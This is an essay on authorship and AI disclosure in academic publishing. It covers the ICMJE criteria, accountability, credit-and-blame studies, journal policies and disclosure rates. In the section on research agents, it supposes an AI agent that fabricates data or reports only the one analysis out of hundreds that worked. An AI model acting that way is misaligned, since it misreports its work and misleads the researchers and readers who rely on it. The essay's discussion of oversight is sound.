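Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers were naming it as a co-author. Hufton (2023) reports in *No artificial intelligence authors, for now* that these papers, some in journals and some on preprint servers, prompted publishers to write new rules. *Nature* and *Science* came out against AI authors in January 2023, and Elsevier changed its policies in February. There was more disagreement about whether researchers should use the tool at all. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, wanted no AI help with manuscripts, while Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could even be an author if it contributed enough. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes an emerging consensus between these positions, which allows researchers to use AI to prepare a paper if they disclose it.

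The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, takes COPE to mean that an author must be answerable, which includes being able to assert the paper's conclusions and stand behind its methods. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) took the same position later in 2023, and journals have not softened it since. *AI and authorship*, a journal policy from September 2026, still bars AI from the byline and holds the human authors solely accountable for everything they submit.

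### The ICMJE criteria

Journals well beyond medicine use the ICMJE's definition of an author. ICMJE (2026) last revised its recommendations in January, when it added a section on AI. The definition itself is in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, and an author must meet all four parts of it:

1. Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
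2. Drafting: writing the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approval: final consent to the version that the journal publishes.
4. Accountability: agreement to answer for all aspects of the work, by making sure that somebody properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An AI system can do much of what the contribution and drafting criteria describe, including analysing data and writing the whole paper. The approval criterion is harder for it to meet, because a program can print "I approve" without consenting to anything. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that valid consent requires an autonomous moral agent who makes informed choices based on its own values.

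The ICMJE mentions only accountability, saying that chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. If a reader cannot reproduce a table two years later, somebody has to find the data and, if there was a mistake, admit it and ask the journal for a correction. A chatbot can generate an explanation of the table, but it has no career to lose if the explanation is false, and nobody can hold it to a promise to investigate.

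The ICMJE tells authors to report AI writing help in the acknowledgments, where they also thank the people who helped with the writing. It advises editors to require the corresponding author, who deals with the journal for the team, to get written permission from everyone thanked there, because readers may assume those people endorse the paper. A language model can't give that permission, so naming one there is more like listing equipment than thanking a colleague.

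Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, go further than the ICMJE and call "AI authorship" a category mistake, which would rule out AI authors however capable the systems became. The ICMJE makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, because it depends only on what present systems cannot do. Resnik and colleagues accept that a future system might become a moral agent. They compare present systems to an eight-year-old, who will probably grow up but cannot vote yet.

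### Credit and accountability before AI

Journals had trouble with bylines long before chatbots. An honorary author, often a head of department, gets credit for a paper despite contributing little to it. A ghost author does substantial work but goes unnamed, and so escapes questions that they may be the best person to answer. Drug companies, for example, have paid medical writers to draft articles for well-known academics to sign. Levy cites the philosopher Quill Kukla's point that a ghostwriter is sometimes at least as well placed as the official authors to take responsibility for a paper.

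In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that journals stop using the word "author". They argued that the byline had suited papers by one person, but on papers by many specialists it hid who deserved credit and who was responsible. They wanted journals to list every participant as a contributor and tell readers what each had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who vouch for the integrity of the whole work.

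Many journals now carry out the first half of this proposal with CRediT, a standard list of fourteen contributor roles. The roles include conceptualization, data curation, software, supervision and writing the original draft, but not guarantor. A reader can learn from a CRediT statement who ran the statistics, but not who will answer for the paper if the statistics are wrong. The statement also doesn't settle who counts as an author because, as the ICMJE points out, a list of contributions leaves open how much someone must contribute to qualify.

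Modern research makes the accountability criterion hard to apply even without AI. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) mentions a 2021 paper in *Anaesthesia* with over 15,000 co-authors, far more than Hardwig's 99 physicists. Levy argues that in such research often no one, not even the lead author, can vouch for every part. If accountability means being able to vouch for the whole paper, a great many human authors fail to meet the criterion, as ChatGPT does. If it only means being able to set up procedures for checking, Levy thinks it is too easy to meet, because a research coordinator with no part in the study could do it.

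Levy offers journals three options. They could drop accountability and give authorship to whoever makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems may already qualify. They could enforce accountability strictly and move most co-authors into a lesser category, "authorship-lite", although some important papers would then have no authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy considers this the smallest change from current practice, and it would still exclude AI.

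Levy is too quick to dismiss the easier reading of accountability. Under that reading, the coordinator would meet the accountability criterion but fail the contribution criterion, and the ICMJE requires authors to meet all four of its criteria. None of Hardwig's physicists could defend every number in their paper, but each could promise that if a number were questioned, they would find the colleague who produced it and make sure the question was answered. That promise is close to the ICMJE's wording, and large teams can keep it. AI systems still fail the accountability criterion because nobody can hold them to such a promise.

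Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, wants journals to revive the guarantor and leave most remaining authorship questions to others. He has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, and some authors now send him two or three full-length manuscripts a week. In his view, a journal needs "an identifiable, sanctionable human" who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Whoever submits a paper takes on this duty, no matter who or what wrote it. Funders and promotion committees can investigate who deserves the credit if they want to.

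Schuklenk argues in part that AI detectors don't work. That is too harsh on the best current ones, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. Even a perfect detector would not show an editor whether the references exist. His plan does create a difficulty for promotion committees, which see only the finished paper and have little to investigate if the journal never asked who did what.

### Whether the author must have written any of it

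Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, holds that scientific authorship has less to do with writing the text than with authorizing it as a fair representation of the evidence. Hurshman and colleagues argue for a similar view in detail by comparing two professors. Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. Charlie writes a draft. Smith evaluates it carefully and asks for changes, which Charlie makes. Smith then checks the argument and the citations, decides that the paper contributes something to the field, and signs it as senior author without having written any of the text.

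Professor Jones does exactly the same things, except that her Charlie is an LLM. She signs as sole author and adds a statement about her use of AI. Smith meets all four ICMJE criteria, since critical review counts as much as drafting. If Smith is an author and Jones made the same contribution, Jones must be an author too. Hurshman and colleagues claim only that a journal can't object on the grounds that Jones isn't the author, unless it is prepared to remove many senior scientists from the author lists of their papers. They don't claim that researchers ought to work this way or that journals should encourage it.

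Unlike Jones, Smith is training a younger colleague. Hurshman and colleagues agree that this difference matters, and worry that junior researchers may lose opportunities or jobs, but the difference does not affect how much either professor contributed to the paper.

A more serious difference is that Smith can rely on her postdoc. He has a reputation to protect and can explain why he chose a particular source, and if he made up a result, he too would have to answer for it. Jones has nobody to share the responsibility with. Hurshman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT got only 7% of its medical references right and invented another 47%. Newer systems do much better, but nobody can assume that their references are sound, so Jones must check more than Smith does. The paper concludes that if she does this properly, she may be more of an author than Smith.

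Jones also gets a better position on the byline than Smith for the same work, since she is both first and last author while Smith comes after Charlie. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a reason to consider giving the LLM an authorial position of its own. That would correct an impression about credit, but it would also create an author that cannot be accountable. The journal could instead note next to Jones's name that a model wrote the draft.

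The analogy works best in fields where people already expect senior authors to leave the writing to others. Hurshman and colleagues accept that literature is different, because finding the words is much of what a poet or novelist does. Philosophy seems to fall in between. Goldstein compares his work with Claude to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student "in some fields", but philosophy is mostly not one of them. Only 17% of papers in major philosophy journals had more than one author in 2021, so readers who see a single name will probably assume that person wrote the paper.

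In *The Apt Curation Model* (2026), Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues asks whether the text succeeds because of the author's skill, instead of using the comparison to a supervisor. He takes this standard from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who judges beliefs much as we might judge an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

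According to Rodrigues, someone who writes with AI can show skill in designing the text, steering the exchange with the model, verifying its output, and combining the results. A text that is good because its author did these things well is an apt performance, and the author deserves credit for it even if a model wrote the sentences. Critics may object that a good result is just luck, since nobody can see how a model arrives at its sentences. Rodrigues replies that responsible curation takes place at a different level of description. This seems right for facts. A historian can confirm that a letter exists and that its contents match the draft without knowing why the model mentioned it.

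Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, praises this account but treats it as a proposal to change the concept of an author. Anyone who proposes such a change must give reasons for it and weigh them against the purposes that lead other people to define authorship differently. People use bylines for different purposes. For a doctor checking a dosage, a careful curator is as good an author as any. But a university hiring a writing teacher may feel misled when it learns that the candidate's ten articles are apt performances of curation.

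### A careful researcher and a careless one

Suppose Dr Lind, a sleep researcher, has followed 400 nurses for a year. She believes irregular shifts harm their sleep more than night shifts do. She gives her data and thesis to an LLM, which drafts the paper. Lind then checks every number against her own analysis, opens every reference, and has the model weaken two claims that went beyond the data.

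Lind meets all the ICMJE criteria. Under the senior author analogy, she is in Jones's position but has contributed more, because she also collected the data. She also has a good claim to authorship under Rodrigues's model, although it may matter who planned the discussion section. In *Who Is the True Author When Writing with AI?*, robingood turns the model into a test for working writers and warns that a text can pass a fact-check and still only express what some plausible expert would believe. Lind could rule this out by asking whether she would defend the discussion at a conference. If she would, there is little reason to deny that she is the author, and the paper needs only an honest note about the drafting.

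Now suppose Lind only skims the draft before submitting it. She still meets the contribution criterion, since she designed the study and gathered the data. She has approved the paper, and by signing the journal's form she has agreed to be accountable for it. But she neither drafted it nor reviewed it critically, so neither she nor anyone else qualifies as its author under the ICMJE's rules.

Hurshman and colleagues agree that irresponsible users of LLMs do not count as authors. Ryan (2026) is stricter. In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, he argues that a scholar who simply submits AI-generated text under their own name makes a false or very misleading claim, even if they disclose where it came from. He proposes a new kind of article, the Research-Discovery Report, in which scholars take credit for reporting what a model found and provide their prompts and other records.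 This format would suit someone who had a model search for an argument better than it would suit Lind, who did run a study.

If the skimmed paper happens to be correct, Lind deserves only part of the credit. The findings about the nurses are sound because she collected good data, but she had no part in making the account of earlier research sound, since that depended on the model happening to be reliable. As models improve, the accuracy of such accounts will depend less on luck, but it still won't be her achievement.

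If the skimmed paper contains an invented study, Lind has to answer for it, even though she never met the drafting criterion. Schuklenk's guarantor is accountable for whatever they submit, and the ICMJE holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. So a researcher who uses AI carelessly can lose their claim to authorship without becoming any less responsible for the paper. Readers can't tell from the printed paper which version of Lind wrote it, which is one reason journals ask for statements about AI use.

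### Less credit, the same blame

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that this imbalance between credit and blame is general. People earn credit for effort, skill and creativity, and a user who gets a good text from an LLM has usually supplied less of these. But people can be blamed for simple carelessness, and publishing a harmful falsehood that a model wrote is just as careless as publishing one found on the internet. They wrote that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit, but standards for assigning blame remain the same", and they expected an "achievement gap", in which AI helps to produce many useful things for which nobody can claim much credit.

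For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the public in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one short story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In one version, Robin wrote the post by hand using information from the internet. In the others, Robin used either a standard LLM or a personalized one, further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

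The researchers collected the data between July and September 2023. After exclusions, they had 1,802 participants, of whom 603 were in China, 463 in the United States, 448 in the United Kingdom and 288 in Singapore. The table gives the change in average rating compared with the version in which Robin used no AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit, standard LLM | Credit, personalized LLM | Blame, standard LLM | Blame, personalized LLM |
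|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because a programming error showed information about LLMs to the participants who were supposed to read about Robin working without one. The researchers could still compare the two kinds of model there, and participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit when the model was personalized.

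When Robin used a standard LLM, participants in all three countries gave Robin much less credit but not significantly less blame. British participants blamed Robin more, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Robin also received more blame than credit in every condition. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the finding that credit fell while blame did not, because it was true even when Robin used no AI, and because participants rated credit and blame on separate scales. About a fifth of the people recruited in Britain and the United States failed a comprehension check and were excluded, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. The study was also done when many people had barely used a chatbot.

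Effort alone doesn't easily explain the credit Robin received for the post written with a personalized model. Robin put no more work into it than into the post from the standard model, yet got nearly as much credit as for writing by hand. Several participants explained that the personalized model had drawn on Robin's earlier work, so they seem to have credited Robin as the source of the ideas. By that reasoning, the careful Dr Lind should keep much of her credit, since the thesis and the data are hers.

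The experiment cannot confirm this, because Robin only skims the post in every version, so participants judged only a careless user. Checking every claim is work that could earn credit too. The findings do suggest why someone might keep quiet about using AI. If they admit it, they may get less credit for a good text and are unlikely to get less blame for a bad one.

### Answering for a research agent

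An AI research agent is a system that can carry out much of a study on its own. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who assigns a project to such an agent. Over the next two weeks, the agent directs other agents and robots, hires a few people for tasks the robots cannot do, analyses the data and writes a paper. The scientist likes the paper, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it.

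It is doubtful whether this scientist contributed enough to be an author, and the agent can't be one. Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They would require people to contribute more from the beginning, so that they qualify. If nobody did, a person might still audit the data, reproduce some of the experiments or suggest another interpretation. An audit would make the paper more trustworthy whether or not it qualified anyone as an author, while an interpretation added to qualify someone might only make the paper longer.

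Resnik and colleagues explain why an AI agent can't take the blame by comparing it to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because moral responsibility also requires being a moral agent and having a relevant duty. The parent meets all three conditions, as a moral agent who had a duty to supervise the child and helped cause the breakage by not doing so. They argue that an AI agent, like the child, is not a moral agent, because it does not understand moral obligations as people do and has no inner motivation to meet them. They admit that this is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency, but those philosophers would still have to explain how a journal could hold software to account.

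According to Resnik and colleagues, scientists who use such agents have three duties. They must oversee the agent throughout the project, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They must disclose what it did. After publication, they must answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to any allegation of misconduct. If the agent made up data, the scientist is morally responsible and may be legally liable.

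Resnik and colleagues concede that this may seem harsh, since universities do not usually hold a principal investigator fully responsible when a student fabricates results. But the student can take the blame in that case, whereas if the researcher does not take the blame for an AI agent, no one does. They also note that United States federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly without intending to deceive. They think using AI in research without reviewing its output would count as reckless, though they want clearer guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins. The careless Dr Lind would be a hard case, because she did give her draft a cursory review over lunch.

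Critics might reply that so much supervision defeats the purpose of a machine that works independently. Resnik and colleagues answer that scientists should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency. That is a good answer if supervision is merely tedious, but one person may be unable to supervise everything that agents produce. Suppose an agent finishes a paper every day, and checking the code, data and references behind each one takes three working days. After a five-day week, the scientist has five papers and has had time to check only one fully. On the view of Resnik and colleagues, the other four have to wait. The duty of oversight then limits how much a scientist may publish, and it is hard to see how the authors Schuklenk describes, with their three manuscripts a week, could be meeting it.

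Even one project can be too much for one person to check. An agent might try several hundred analyses and report the one that worked, and a scientist who checks only the reported analysis would find nothing wrong. The project may also draw on three specialties when the scientist knows only one. Human teams deal with this by dividing the work among people who can each answer for their own part, as Hardwig's physicists did. Levy's option of holding authors accountable only for what they contributed would suit such teams, but it fails when an agent did the statistics, because no person is then responsible for them.

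Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that research teams appoint an AI validator or AI guarantor, who would oversee the AI-assisted parts of a project and take responsibility for their integrity. That person would need access to the AI agent's full records, enough expertise to understand them, and the authority to hold a paper back. Without these, the guarantor could take the blame for an error but would have had little chance of preventing it.

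## AI disclosure statements in academic journals

In an AI disclosure statement, an author tells editors or readers that they used AI and, in fuller versions, what they used it for and how somebody checked the result. Most leading journals require a statement, but very few published papers contain one. Journals also differ in what authors must declare, so a paper that follows one journal's rules may break another's.

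### Three policies from late 2026

Philosophers who submit to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) must declare any use of AI in conceiving, researching or writing a paper, in a statement straight after the abstract. The rule comes from BJPS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (October 2026). Editors and referees see the statement during anonymous review, so authors must not identify themselves in it. One sentence is enough to disclose AI translation. For anything more complicated, authors must add an appendix or online supplement with the tools, dates and exact prompts, so that readers can reconstruct what the authors did.

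Declaring a use of AI does not make it acceptable. The editors strongly discourage authors from using AI to generate arguments, examples or summaries of the literature, or even to improve a paper's readability. The more an author has used AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. They object less to using AI for preliminary reading lists and code for formal models. They justify the policy by saying that philosophy is a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", though they call the policy precautionary and expect to revise it.

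Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (September 2026) outlines milder guidelines for books and journals. Authors must be open about any significant use of AI and verify whatever it generates. Akira Kato, discussing law journals in *Generating the New World* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), writes that Oxford's titles and others generally require authors to disclose anything beyond minimal uses such as language checking. Oxford's earlier rule, according to *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, required authors to disclose AI use both in the methods or acknowledgments and in the cover letter to the editors.

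Individual Oxford journals can ask for more. According to the software company BioRender, *Adaptation* has required authors to state which tool and version they used, where and why they used it, and how they validated the output. The *European Journal of International Law* went further in July 2026 by limiting the AI's share of the work. The authors' intellectual contribution must clearly outweigh the AI's, and the AI may not have done anything that would have made a human a co-author. Kato objects that legal scholars have never agreed on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship, so the comparison gives editors little guidance.

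The third policy covers *PLOS Medicine*, a journal from the non-profit publisher PLOS. Routledge (2026) introduced the latest changes in December, on behalf of the journal's staff editors, in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* tells authors to report AI use in a dedicated part of the Methods section, or in the acknowledgments if there is no Methods section. According to *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from the manuscript-screening company Manusights, PLOS exempts the use of AI for spelling, grammar and rephrasing for clarity, and recommends but does not require disclosing its use for translation.

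| | BJPS | Oxford University Press | PLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to declare | Any use in conceiving, researching or writing | Any significant use | Use that generates or revises content or supports the research, except language polishing |
| Who sees the statement | Editors, referees and readers | Editors and readers, under the earlier rule | Editors, referees and readers |
| Detail | Tools, dates and exact prompts | Varies by journal | Tools, how authors used them, parts affected, and how authors checked the output |
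| If an author omits it | Possible retraction | The announcement sets no penalty | Rejection, retraction or an editorial notice, and possibly a report to the author's institution |

A German philosopher of medicine who uses a chatbot to make her English read more smoothly must disclose this to the BJPS, whose editors may count it against her, but not to *PLOS Medicine*. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts basic grammar checks from disclosure, but not substantive changes to sentence structure. Springer Nature exempts "AI assisted copy editing", which includes changes for readability and style, according to the wording reproduced in Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use*.

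A bigger difference is that PLOS asks authors how they evaluated the tool's output, and the BJPS does not. BJPS authors must take responsibility for everything in the paper, but a declaration could meet every listed requirement without showing whether anyone had checked the references.

The BJPS will also have trouble catching authors who don't disclose AI use. To protect confidentiality, it bars editors and referees from putting manuscripts into AI tools, including the detector Pangram, so they have to rely on their own reading or on a mistake such as an invented source. PLOS treats failure to disclose AI use as misrepresentation of methods, contributions or results, and according to Manusights it may use detection tools.

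### How many authors disclose

The largest study so far, He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), found that disclosure of AI use was close to zero. It covered 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of about 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy the researchers could find, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

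He and Bu also obtained the full text of 164,579 papers. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and then used a language model to separate statements about writing help from descriptions of AI in the research itself. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 disclosed using AI for help with writing, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. He and Bu estimated that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed such signs.

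AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu conclude that the policies have failed to restrain it, though they add that this may not be the policies' purpose. They couldn't tell what happened when a journal introduced its rule, because they did not know the dates, and some rules may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample. The disclosure figures are stronger evidence against the policies. Only two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. A policy therefore doesn't seem to have made disclosure much more likely, unless journals with a policy published far fewer of the papers in the sample.

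The ratio of 40 to one overstates how often authors broke disclosure rules. Some wrote for journals that had no rule. Others probably used AI only to polish their English, which many journals allowed without disclosure, and He and Bu's method cannot distinguish polishing from drafting. A disclosure made only in a cover letter would also not appear in the published paper.

Newer figures from medicine are roughly eight to thirteen times the latest rate in He and Bu's sample. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use when submitting to JAMA Network and BMJ journals. Authors may be more willing to disclose AI use to an editor than to the public, but the letters also cover different journals from the sample. At the JAMA Network, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting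 or refining language.

Estimates of actual use vary widely. An analysis of 1.1 million papers, cited in *AI in transplantation*, found that language models had modified up to 22% of abstracts in computer science and about 9% in the life sciences. Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, estimate that nearly 90% of orthopaedic papers contain some AI-generated text. These figures are hard to compare because one method may count a long paper for a single AI-generated sentence that another method would miss. Still, estimated use is far higher than disclosed use in every field.

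### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

Language models overuse certain words, and researchers can measure how often those words appear. He and Bu start from the typical frequencies of adjectives in human writing and in AI writing. They treat a group of abstracts, such as one month's, as a mixture of the two, and calculate which mixture would make the adjectives they actually see most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. For a single word, the idea comes down to one equation, where α is the share of abstracts written with AI:

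observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 2% of abstracts by people, 12% of abstracts by AI, and 40 of this month's 1,000 abstracts (4%). The equation gives α = 0.2, so about 200 of the 1,000 were written with AI. But only 24 of those 200 contain the word, as do 16 of the 800 that people wrote unaided. An editor who accused all 40 authors of using AI would be wrong about 16 of them and would miss 176 others.

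Using many adjectives makes the estimate for the whole group much better, but it still doesn't identify individual authors who used AI. The method never classifies individual papers, so it has no error rate for them. He and Bu warn that it may count formulaic technical prose, or the habits of people writing in a second language, as AI writing. The average paper in their full-text sample already contained about 15 of the words they associate with AI before ChatGPT, and more than 30 by 2025. This increase is strong evidence that scientific writing changed, but an author's fondness for those words is very weak evidence that the author used AI.

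He and Bu tested their results in three other ways. They counted how often 110 words typical of AI appeared, and they measured how far word frequencies had risen above the trend of 2021 and 2022. These measures correlated closely with the main estimate (0.94 and 0.98), but like it, they depend on word frequencies, so they could have the same errors. ZeroGPT, an online detector that they ran on 30 abstracts a month, gave a correlation of only 0.66. He and Bu suspect that it misses light AI editing.

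Detectors such as Pangram can classify single documents, and the best rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. But if a detector wrongly flagged one human-written paper in a thousand, a publisher that screened 50,000 such papers would get 50 false positives. Even a correct flag may not show that the author broke the journal's rules, because the author may have used AI only in ways the journal allows without disclosure.

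### Why authors keep quiet

Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers around the world and found strong support for disclosing AI use, but 74% were unclear about which uses to disclose. Because the rules were vague, one respondent tended to "make sure my AI use is undetectable", hiding uses that they might not have needed to declare.

Many journals require authors to disclose the use of AI for editing but not for checking grammar. Matsubara (2026) criticizes this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*. Authors cannot always tell whether AI has edited their text or only corrected its grammar. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to correct only the grammar of student essays, the models also changed the meaning.

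Fear is the other common explanation. In Oxford's survey, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. RheumNow, reporting on new guidance from *JAMA*, also mentions authors who stay silent because they expect biased reviews. Matsubara thinks authors may feel they can't win, since a polished paper with an AI statement might score lower, while a journal might ask why they didn't get AI help with an important but awkwardly written paper. The fear is reasonable, because readers tend to trust a text less once they learn AI helped write it.

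Loi (2025) argues in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* that authors are under the most pressure to understate AI help in the papers where openness matters most. Because a disclosure stays attached to a paper permanently, an author has little to lose by admitting AI help with a minor article but a great deal to lose with one that might make their career. Loi thinks authors can understate what the AI did without lying. They may remember the final draft, which they rewrote by hand, better than the early conversations that shaped the argument. They may compare themselves with someone who accepts everything a chatbot suggests and feel that they hardly used it. Or they may write that they "consulted" AI tools, which is true of almost any amount of use. Loi offers these as plausible mechanisms and has no data on how common they are.

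People can also sign a text without feeling that it is theirs. In 2023, Fiona Draxler and colleagues named this the AI ghostwriter effect, after two experiments in which 30 and 96 participants produced short texts with an AI system. Participants did not feel that they owned or had written the generated text, yet they did not publicly name the system as its author. Tailoring the system to the participant did not change this, but participants with more influence over the text felt more ownership of it. They were more likely to see the ghostwriter as the text's owner when they believed it was a person rather than an AI. The gap between perceived owner and named author was therefore wider for human ghostwriters, although participants justified their choices similarly in both cases.

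The gap was wider for human ghostwriters, which suggests that embarrassment about AI only partly explains it, since people have long signed what others wrote for them. The experiments are also an imperfect guide to journals, which ask authors to disclose AI help but do not let them name AI as an author. Someone who would never list a chatbot as an author might still be willing to acknowledge its help in a footnote.

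Some researchers could not give a full account of their AI use even if they wanted to. Only 36% of those in Oxford's survey keep a record of it, although 80% say they always cross-check AI output. If both figures are right, many researchers check AI output without keeping a record and have to reconstruct what they did from memory when a journal asks.

### What three kinds of statement reveal about checking

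Dr Lind, the invented sleep researcher who had a language model draft her paper on 400 nurses, could describe her use of AI in several ways. The shortest is a bare statement:

> The author used AI in the preparation of this manuscript.

She could instead publish a log of her prompts, which might begin like this:

> 3 March 2026: "Draft an introduction from the attached notes on shift work and sleep."
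>
> 3 March 2026: "Add earlier studies of nurses and cut the length by a third."
>
> 5 March 2026: "Write up the results from the attached tables."
>
> 9 March 2026: "The second claim in the discussion is too strong. Weaken it."

Or she could go through the paper section by section:

> A language model drafted the introduction from the author's notes and suggested eleven references. The author opened all eleven and removed two that did not support the text. The model drafted the results from the author's tables, and the author compared every number with her own analysis. The model also drafted the discussion from the author's outline, and the author had it weaken two claims that went beyond the data. The author has kept all prompts and drafts and will send them on request.

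A bare statement that AI was used doesn't tell readers whether the author checked the text. An author who only skimmed the draft could sign it as truthfully as one who checked it carefully. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls such statements "often true but weak" because they cover anything from a grammar check to an AI-made argument.

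The log shows much more about origin. The introduction started from Lind's own notes, and the last prompt shows that she read the discussion closely enough to object to something. The log does not show whether she opened any of the references, because doing that in a library or browser leaves no prompt. Two authors can have identical logs even if one spent a week verifying the draft and the other submitted it the same afternoon.

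Lind specifies what she checked only in the section-by-section account. The careless Lind could not sign it without lying about particular things, and anyone who looked up the references might catch her, but the account is still only her word. Suppose that 60 of 100 authors check their drafts and 40 don't. If all of them sign a bare statement, a reader can be 60% confident that a given author checked. If all 60 careful authors sign a detailed account and only ten of the careless ones lie and sign it too, the reader's confidence in a signed account rises to 60 out of 70, or about 86%. If all 40 lie, it falls back to 60%. Detailed statements are therefore more useful to a journal if it occasionally verifies one.

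Xexéo's own proposal resembles the third sample. It can describe AI involvement in a whole document, a chapter, a section or a single paragraph. The basic version has three headings, Form, Generation and Evaluation, and a longer version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. Xexéo keeps the headings separate because they vary independently, which a single scale from "no AI" to "all AI" would hide. For example, a passage can be AI-generated but fully reviewed, or traceable, with every prompt on file, but poorly evaluated.

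There is little evidence yet that structured statements help. Xexéo demonstrates the model on the article that proposes it. He also describes DAISY, a form that takes authors through their AI use. In a trial, it made disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. Such a trial shows that authors can be more informative, but only an experiment on readers could establish whether readers then trust the right papers.

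Lloyd (2025), in *Epistemic responsibility*, proposes a header at the top of the paper. The sample header lists the model, the date and the sections it contributed to, and on a separate line the person who checked the AI content, with contact details for questions. That person, who may be the author or a research assistant, confirms that the references exist and support the claims, and that the text does not copy another source. Of all these formats, Lloyd's comes closest to naming someone accountable for the AI's part of the work. The proposal also requires authors to set off AI text with a different font or block quotations, which seems impractical for a draft that an author has rewritten sentence by sentence.

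### The cost to honest authors

Long logs of AI use mostly go unread. Loi wrote an article with extensive AI help and documented the process in an appendix as long as the article itself, with even longer supplementary material. A referee who already struggles to find time for the paper is unlikely to read the prompts too. Loi proposes a new kind of journal whose reviewers would test whether the author's prompts contain enough thought to produce the argument, but such reviewers would be hard to find.

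A log can be useful even if hardly anyone opens it. When a reader finds a false claim, the log may show where it came from and which other passages came from the same session. So it makes sense to print a short account of the checking and keep the log on file. The BMJ asks authors to consider a similar summary of the input, the output and how they reviewed it, according to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*. The BJPS also lets authors combine a short statement with a long appendix. But its model for the short statement only notes that the writing "involved the use of AI" and points to the appendix, so anyone who reads only the abstract won't learn how AI was used.

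Disclosure also exposes honest authors to work and risk that others avoid. They spend time keeping records and writing statements. In Oxford's survey, the researchers who had gained most from AI worried most about this paperwork, and they were more often early in their careers. At the BJPS, an author who discloses AI use gives the editors grounds to reject the paper, while one who doesn't risks retraction only if somebody finds out. The editors are entitled to prefer human writing, but their rule relies on authors to report themselves.

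Requiring disclosure in fewer cases would reduce the burden. According to Xexéo, Resnik and Hosseini would require it only when AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. The German philosopher who wanted smoother English would then be exempt, but Dr Lind, whose use was plainly significant, would still have to disclose it.

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) has tried to remove the stigma of disclosing AI use. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in November that every paper must now carry an explicit AI disclosure statement, and that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. Because every paper has a statement, having one no longer singles an author out, and an author who used AI can hide it only by making a false statement. But the editors can promise this only for their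 own decisions, and a hiring committee that reads the statement years later could still penalize the author.

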